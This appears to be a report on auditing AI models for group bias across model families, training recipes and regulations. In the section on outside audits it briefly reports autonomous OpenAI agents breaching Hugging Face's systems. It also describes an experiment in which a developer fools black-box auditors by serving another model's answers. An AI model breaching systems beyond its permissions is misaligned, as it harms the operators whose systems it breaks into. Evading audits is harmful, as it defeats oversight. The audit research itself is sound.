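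Different age groupings may explain why this result seems to conflict with the retinal study by Zhou and colleagues, in which the pretraining data shifted an age gap. Zhou and colleagues compared patients under 40 with those over 70, whereas Zoellin and colleagues divided patients at 60, which would average away much of an effect at the extremes.

### Families of language models

Buyers of language models usually choose between release families rather than architectures, because nearly all the leading products are transformers. *Bias Similarity Measurement* provides the broadest comparison of these families, with more than a million prompts for its 30 models. It treats comparisons between companies as purely observational, since the companies' data, designs and training all differ. It draws firmer conclusions from comparing a base model with the version its developer trained to follow instructions.

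Some patterns follow model family. Instruction-tuned Gemma models tend to abstain on BBQ questions that lack the information needed to answer them. Earlier Llama models mostly kept the leanings of their base versions, but Llama 3.1 moved closer to Gemma's behaviour, so the pattern changed between generations of the same family.

The main bias score for these questions runs from −100 to 100, where 0 is neutral and positive values are stereotyped:

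*score = 100 × (1 − share of abstentions) × (2 × share of stereotyped answers among the rest − 1)*

Suppose that 80% of the answers a model gives are stereotyped. If it abstains on half the questions, the score is 100 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 30. If it abstains on 95%, the score falls to 3, although the answers it gives are just as stereotyped.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
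| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.59 | 1.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.42 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.95 | 15.71 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6.95 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −3.89 | 5.83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.36 | 0.15 |

Instruction tuning brought the score closer to zero in 8 of the 12 pairs, but moved it further away in some small models. The tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B abstained more often where the base version had given answers that went against the stereotype, so its remaining answers were more stereotyped.

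The published scores also allow a rough comparison of family and recipe. Across the 24 Llama and Gemma models in those pairs, family accounts for only about 7% of the variance in scores, so it is a poor predictor of a model's score. The average is 4.3 for Llama and 1.4 for Gemma, a difference of 2.9 points that could easily be chance. Instruction tuning raised or lowered a model's score by an average of 4.2 points. The remaining 93% of the variance isn't all due to the recipe, because it includes differences in size and generation.

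A change in how often a model abstains may not carry over to other tasks. The researchers also used UnQover, a test that offers two people as answers and no "unknown" option. Models that had looked neutral often showed clear preferences on UnQover, including GPT-4o mini, which often abstained on BBQ but favoured women here. When the researchers compared the internal representations of base and tuned models, matching layers had similarity scores above 0.94 out of a maximum of 1. They infer that tuning mostly changes when a model answers and leaves the underlying associations in place. The results fit that explanation, but a high overall similarity could hide a small change that matters a great deal for one group. Abstention also doesn't explain all of the reduction in bias, since Llama 3.1 8B's average bias score fell from 31 to 5 on questions that do have a clear answer.

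### Ten models with different gender biases

Newer models differ even more. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026) tested ten models from nine companies. In the first experiment, each model read sentences written as if by a young child, such as one about a favourite doll or action figure, and imagined the writer's name, age and gender. Mistral Small 4 went against the stereotype for 39% of the masculine sentences and 16% of the feminine ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 1% and 31%. Across all ten models, three went against the stereotype significantly more often for feminine sentences, two did so for masculine sentences, and five showed no significant difference.

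In the second experiment, the models rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) whether it is acceptable to abuse or torture a person to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The researchers asked each question 50 times. These are some of the average ratings for abuse:

| Model | Victim is a woman | Victim is a man | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 6.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 5.52 |
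| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 5.06 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 7.00 | 7.00 | 0.00 |

Bolzoni and Capraro say they cannot explain why the models diverge, because the companies keep their training data, fine-tuning and safety measures secret. Even without that secrecy, the divergence would be hard to explain, because the study tested only one model from most companies, so architecture varies together with recipe, seed and company. They used all but one of the models through their ordinary apps, so hidden instructions or filters could also contribute to the divergence.

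Among the few related products in the study, family didn't seem to predict the size of the gender gap. One Claude model rated abusing a man 5.5 points more acceptable than abusing a woman, while the other, Claude Fable 5, had a gap of only 0.3 points. Copilot, which said it ran on a model from the GPT-5 family, had no gap, while GPT-5.5 had a gap of 5 points. Claude Fable 5's gap is small partly because the averages leave out refusals, and it refused to answer 16 of the 50 questions about abusing a woman but none of those about a man.

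### Similarity without a fairness measure

Some evidence favours release families. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models to interpret 15 fictional psychotherapy cases, 30 times each. They converted each response into numbers that represent its meaning, then measured each model's "dissent", the average distance between its responses and the other models' responses to the same case.

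Dissent varied by 0.0069 between models in the same release line, such as the two Mistral models, and by 0.0146 between lines, a ratio of 0.47 (95% interval 0.44 to 0.50). The interval overstates the precision of this ratio through another case of pseudoreplication, because the researchers resampled the 450 runs when only five lines had two models and the rest had one. Vega-Barbas and colleagues limit their conclusion to those five lines.

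Two models that dissent from the rest of the panel by similar amounts may still disagree with each other. They could differ from the panel in different directions, just as two towns can each be 50 miles from London and 100 miles apart.

The study also doesn't measure fairness, because it never varied the patient's gender, ethnicity or age to see whether the interpretation changed. Two models with nearly identical dissent could still treat a female patient quite differently. An auditor could use the result as a reason to test whether gaps between patient groups are similar within a model line, but not as a substitute for that test.

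## What would an audit by recipe involve, and do the rules ask for it?

New York City's law on hiring software, the EU's AI Act, and the US Food and Drug Administration's system for medical devices each apply to a particular product or model, not to a model family or training recipe. They differ mostly in which changes to the product or model require a new assessment.

### New York City: a year of decisions

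New York's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or labels job candidates, if its output is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules human judgement. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. Under *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* in the Rules of the City of New York, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides it by the highest group's rate. The audit does not have to cover error rates. The required figures could therefore show no disparity between two groups selected at equal rates, even if the tool rejected far more of the qualified people in one of them.

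The data normally come from the tool's past decisions about real applicants. Under the full rules, which AGORA reproduces unofficially in *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, a vendor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, but an employer can rely on the resulting audit only if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The employers don't have to be hiring for similar jobs, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

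The unit of audit is therefore the deployed tool, and an employer cannot rely on an audit of a related product. But the rules do not define when an updated tool becomes a different one. If a vendor retrains its model in June, an audit from January would apparently remain valid until the following January. The next audit might then mix decisions made by the old and new versions.

The city's worked example also shows that some of the required figures can mean little. The tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.789, just below the familiar 0.8 cut-off. Selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.90. The rules do not require an uncertainty interval around these figures, but they let the auditor leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, including this one.

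Employers have to publish the audit results, but Local Law 144 does not require them to act on bad results, though other discrimination laws may. Enforcement is likely to get tougher. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that the city agency has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

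### The EU: planned and unplanned changes

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models such as GPT or Gemini. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Before selling one, the provider has to assess whether it meets the Act's requirements, which include examining the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The Act sets no numerical limit on how much a system's results can differ between groups.

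The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Systems that keep learning can change without a new assessment if the provider specified and documented the changes in advance. Retraining therefore does not automatically require a new assessment, but a provider who retrains outside the plan must check whether the change affects compliance, which in practice means testing the model again.

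Although the unit of assessment is the system, the Act comes close to requiring a record of the recipe. The technical documentation for a high-risk system must describe the training methods, the training data and the tests for discriminatory impacts. Providers of general-purpose models must also document how they trained them, but the Act does not require a fairness audit of every such model. Most of this documentation goes to the authorities or to companies that build on the model, not to the public.

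As a rough test, European Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat whoever modifies a general-purpose model as a new provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. That threshold would be a poor trigger for a fairness audit because it would miss small modifications that affect bias results. Deng and colleagues, for example, changed a model's accuracy on a bias benchmark by 13 points by training it on a single question.

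The high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, amended the Act in July 2026. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for uses such as hiring and credit now start on 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, which would most likely include the hospital's X-ray software, start on 2 August 2028. The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. The first, on quality management, came out in October 2026.

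Auditors also need to know which groups people belong to, and European privacy law restricts the use of data such as ethnicity and health. The amendments in *AI Act Documents* include a new Article 4a, which lets providers of high-risk systems process such data, with safeguards, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

### The FDA: changes agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises individual medical devices, including software. Many reach the market because the manufacturer shows they are substantially equivalent to an older device. This is a little like judging a model by its family, but the manufacturer must still submit evidence about the new device. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires another submission.

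Since December 2022, US law has allowed an exception for changes made under a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, explains how it will collect data, retrain and test the model, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. The X-ray vendor might get approval to retrain every six months on new images with the same objective and network. Switching from radiologists' reports to lists of findings would fall outside that plan.

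This is the closest of the three to an approved recipe, because the FDA reviews the procedure for producing future versions as well as the current one. A plan could limit gaps between groups, but the FDA judges safety and effectiveness and has no general limit of that kind.

| Rules | Unit | What requires a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Deployed tool | A year has passed |
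| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | AI system | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Released model | No fairness audit required, but the provider must keep documentation current |
| FDA | Device, plus any authorised plan for changing it | A significant change outside the plan |

### The audit, step by step

Nothing in these rules stops a buyer or regulator from asking for more. A workable audit by recipe would have six steps.

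1. The developer records the recipe, including how many runs it trained and how it chose the one to release.
2. The developer trains several runs of the recipe where it can afford to, or hands over those it already has.
3. The auditor chooses the measures and limits, then tests every run on the same people. The report gives one interval for the choice of test subjects and another for the spread between runs.
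4. The auditor fixes the decoding settings, or the range of settings that users are likely to choose, since these can change which model looks more biased.
5. The auditor and developer agree on which later changes will require a new audit.
6. The auditor tests the released model itself, on people whose data played no part in choosing it.

The last step is needed because a released model, not its recipe, turns down job applicants, and that model may have an unusually wide gap for its recipe. An audit of the recipe therefore cannot replace an audit of the model. The first five steps help work out how far the result applies to the next version.

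### What to write down

Vladimirova and colleagues propose a standard record for the test, called a Fairness Card. Their card for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, identifies the exact weights and number format. It lists the groups, prompts, decoding settings, number of samples, scoring rules and test date. It also defines what counts as a refusal and records that refusals were kept in the data. They state on the card that their result does not extend to other versions of Qwen or to other model families.

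Their test shows why the prompts have to be recorded. Qwen wrote four kinds of text about Christian and Muslim women and men in four occupations. The researchers counted the texts that contained any of 12 stereotype words, such as "submissive" or "aggressive", and flagged the model if the rate for any group exceeded 5%.

| Kind of text | Highest rate for any group | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources memo | 4.0% | Not flagged |
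| Description of a job applicant | 6.5% | Flagged |
| Report of a workplace incident | 13.0% | Flagged |
| Story | 23.0% | Flagged |

An auditor who used only memos would have passed the model, and one who used only stories would have failed it. (The memo result is less certain than the table suggests, because the project page for *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* also gives a range for memos that reaches 6.5%.)

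But the verdict depends on a rate, not on a difference between groups, and stories probably contain more aggressive characters than memos do, whoever they are about. The rates for stories ranged from 13.5% to 23.0% across the four groups, a gap of 9.5 points, but with 200 stories per group, chance alone would typically produce a gap of nearly 6 points. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the kind of prompt matters than that the model treats these four groups differently. An audit by recipe should therefore use the same prompts for every recipe. It should also use several kinds of prompts, because different instruments can disagree about which model is more biased.

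Vladimirova and colleagues also tested a Mistral model as the company served it in May 2026. The model had to guess whether Philippe or Elena was the manager, given a prompt designed to favour Elena. Elena led by 24 points when the model's answers had little randomness, but Philippe led by 2 when they had more. They call this a flipped verdict, but each setting produced only 50 answers, so Philippe led by a single answer, and the loss of Elena's lead is the more important change.

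A Fairness Card documents the test but not the training. For an audit by recipe, the developer would need to add the objective, the sources and sampling of the data, the starting weights, the optimiser and its schedule, any post-training and the training seeds. The developer should also supply a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if the weights do, so that a regulator can later check that the released model is the one submitted. The developer should also report the number of runs, since it could otherwise submit only the one that happened to score best.

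### One gap, two intervals

Suppose the X-ray vendor trains four runs of a recipe, and the gaps in true positive rate between two groups of patients are 5, 7, 9 and 11 points. The vendor releases the run with the 7-point gap. If the standard error from the choice of patients is 1.5 points, the 95% confidence interval for that model's gap is about 4 to 10 points.

A hospital that will receive retrained versions also needs to know where the next run might land. The four runs have an average of 8 points and a standard deviation of 2.6. With so few runs, the 95% range for a fifth is

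*8 ± 3.18 × 2.6 × √(1 + 1/4)*

or about −1 to 17 points. The multiplier is 3.18 instead of the usual 1.96 because four runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The true range is wider still, because all four runs share whatever error comes from testing them on the same patients.

If the hospital's limit is 12 points, it can accept the released model but cannot assume the next model will pass. Ginjala and colleagues' threshold of 0.30 for speech systems serves a similar purpose.

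### Starting from the family's results

An auditor who already has results for other models in the family doesn't have to ignore them. A hierarchical estimate combines the new measurement with the family's average, and gives more weight to whichever is more informative:

*estimate = w × measured gap + (1 − w) × family average*

*w = recipe variance / (recipe variance + run variance + sampling variance)*

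The recipe variance measures how much recipes in the family differ. In the invented example with twelve models, it was 24, the variance between runs (including measurement error) was 2, and family A had an average gap of 10 points. Suppose an auditor tests one run of a new recipe in that family and finds a gap of 16 points. Because recipes vary much more than runs, the new measurement gets a weight of 24/26, or 0.92, and the family's average gets only 0.08. The estimate of the new recipe's gap is therefore 15.5 points.

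If the auditor could test only a few people and sampling added a variance of 25, the weight would fall to 24/51, or 0.47, and the estimate would fall to 12.8. The family's results would also matter more if its recipes had similar gaps. With a recipe variance of 1 and no extra sampling noise, the estimate would be 12.

Before anyone tests the new recipe, the family's average is also the best guess, but a very imprecise one. Family A's average comes from only three recipes, so the 95% range for a new recipe runs from about −1 to 21 points. That range assumes the variances are exactly right, which they won't be, because they also come from a handful of recipes.

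The method disadvantages people harmed by an unusually bad model because it pulls every estimate towards the family average, so a poor recipe in a good family looks better than its own test result. An auditor can sensibly use the combined estimate to decide which models to test first and how many people to include. The verdict should give priority to the released model's own result and interval, and a good family average should not turn a failure into a pass.

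### Which changes should trigger a new audit?

If every edit to a model required a full audit, developers might update less often, even when an update would fix a bias, so it makes sense to match the test to the change.

| Change | Test |
|---|---|
| New architecture, objective or pretraining data | Full audit |
| Any further training, however short | Full audit of the released model |
| Same recipe, new run | Main group gaps, compared with the recorded spread between runs |
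| New decoding defaults, system prompt or safety filter | Generated text and refusals |
| New hardware or number format | Same people as before, with a full audit if the interval reaches the limit |
| New population of users | New sample from that population |
| New screen layout, same inputs and outputs | None |

The second row is the most likely to annoy developers. It is stricter than the EU guidelines on modified models because the amount of further training predicts its effect poorly.

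In principle, an audit result can remain valid after an update without a new test if the update belongs to a class of changes that don't affect the measured property. But a change can preserve one measure and not another. The invented lender approved 55 people from group A and 36 from group B. Suppose an update keeps those totals but approves 50 repayers and 5 defaulters in group A, and 24 repayers and 12 defaulters in group B. The gap in selection rates is still 19 points, but the gap in true positive rates has grown from 15 points to 40, because the model now approves every repayer in group A and only 60% of those in group B.

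Frequent testing also raises the risk of false alarms. A vendor that updates a fair model every two weeks and tests each version at the 5% level has about a 74% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the tests are independent. The auditor can check a first alarm with a larger test. Small changes can also add up unnoticed. If each of 26 updates widens the gap by 0.3 points, no single change looks worrying, but the total is almost 8 points. The auditor should therefore compare each version with the version in the last full audit, not with the one just before it.

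### Can outsiders do this?

Companies often keep their training recipes secret, and some publish little about bias. Vladimirova and colleagues found that recent technical reports range from giving scores on one or two benchmarks to barely discussing bias, as in DeepSeek's report on its third model.

An auditor does not need the recipe to measure a gap. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps in average predictions between two groups, then trained a second network, acting as the auditor, to estimate each gap. To test what helps, they varied how many queries the auditor could make, how large it was, and whether it saw only the classifier's answers or its internal layers too.

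More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points once the auditing network was reasonably large. Enlarging that network reduced the error by 2 to 10 points, and access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3. One would expect this, since a group gap is a difference between average outputs. But the study used synthetic classifiers with five inputs and did not cover differences in error rates or open-ended text. "Compute" in the study means the size of the auditing network, so the results do not show how much computing power an auditor needs to repeat a developer's training.

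Access mattered much more when the developer might cheat. In another experiment, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance at detecting this. Seeing the raw scores and all the hidden layers raised the detection score (AUC) from 0.50 to about 0.7 on average, which is still far from reliable. A black-box audit can therefore give an accurate figure for the wrong model. If a regulator can see the weights, checking their fingerprint would help. For a closed service, an auditor could send some of the same questions through ordinary customer accounts and compare the answers.

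Even serious incidents do not guarantee access. Goyal and colleagues report that after autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The researchers could not query the main model involved.

Secrecy therefore limits an audit by recipe, but it makes reusing earlier results harder more than it hinders the first test. If a developer won't disclose what has changed, the buyer can treat each version as a new recipe and test it. A developer who wants an earlier audit to count for a new version should have to supply evidence that the new version is similar enough, confidentially if necessary.

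### Who can afford several runs?

The cost of retraining depends almost entirely on the type of model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* describes training about 4 million small models on tables of personal data, at an estimated computing cost of roughly $165. Repeating the pretraining of a leading language model would cost far too much to require in every audit.

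Some less complete options take less compute, such as repeating only the final stage of training or, for small networks, comparing late checkpoints from one run. Developers may also have several runs left over from tuning the model. If the developer can supply only one run, the auditor should report a result for that model and make no claim about the recipe.

### A legal reason to compare runs

US discrimination law gives some developers a reason to train more than one model anyway. A practice can be unlawful if it has a disparate impact, meaning that it unjustifiably disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. The rules for employment, housing and credit have followed roughly the same three steps. First, the plaintiff shows that the practice has a disparate impact. The defendant can then show a legitimate business reason for it. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative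 that serves the same purpose with less disparate impact.

For an algorithm, the alternative might be a model from another run of the same recipe, or from a slightly different recipe, that is equally accurate and has a smaller gap in selection rates between groups. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies should have a duty to look for such a model before they deploy one. Rejected applicants usually can't run this search themselves, because it requires the training data and the means to retrain. The developer already compares many versions for accuracy and could compare their selection-rate gaps at the same time.

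This proposal concerns what the law should require, but it has some precedent. Under federal guidelines from 1978, an employer who justifies a selection test with a validity study should make a reasonable search for alternatives with less adverse impact. More recently, an independent monitor of Upstart, which uses machine learning to assess loans, found models with less disparate impact and comparable performance, without exploring every stage of development.

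Critics reply that such a search might never end, since the next run could always be fairer. *Statistical Guarantees* offers a stopping rule. The developer sets the smallest improvement that would justify the cost of one more run, then keeps training models that are accurate enough for the business until this holds:

*smallest gap so far × upper bound on the chance of beating it < smallest worthwhile improvement*

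The left side is a ceiling on the expected improvement, because a gap cannot shrink by more than its full size. After *t* runs, the upper bound on the chance is

*1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))*

where δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails at some point in the search. The table applies the rule to a developer whose best model has a gap of 10 points, with δ at 5%.

| Runs so far | Upper bound on the chance that the next run is better | Ceiling on expected improvement |
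|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 4.4 points |
| 60 | 11% | 1.1 points |
| 158 | 5% | 0.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.1 points |

If half a point is the smallest worthwhile improvement, the developer can stop after 158 runs. The rule is cautious because its bound has to hold even for a developer who has been unlucky and who can stop at any time. On average, the 61st run has a 1-in-61 chance of beating the first 60. In experiments on income, employment and mortgage data, the true expected gain from another model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 runs, and in several cases after fewer than ten. The rule often required tens more models than necessary, and sometimes many more.

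The developer can also apply the rule to recipes by fixing a list in advance and drawing a recipe from it at random for each run. The rule does not cover the way developers usually work, where each result influences what they try next. The experiments used only 3,000 records at a time, and larger datasets might leave less variation between runs to exploit.

Choosing the fairest of 158 runs is a good way to find a fair model, but it conflicts with an honest audit of the recipe because the chosen run is a poor estimate of how fair the recipe is. Some of the chosen model's advantage will also be luck in the test data. The rule allows for this luck only by assuming that it follows a regular pattern, so the developer still needs to test the chosen model on new people and report how many runs it rejected.

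Passing the rule would not guarantee a win in court, because there is no settled standard for how much a company must spend. In 2020, the US housing department said an alternative must not impose "materially greater costs". In 2023, it said some extra cost would not rule out an alternative.

Federal policy has since turned against the doctrine. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to deprioritize disparate-impact enforcement, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had urged lenders to search for alternatives, proposed removing disparate impact from its credit rules. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so workers can still sue under it. Employers' reasons to compare runs now come more from private lawsuits and state and local law than from federal regulators.
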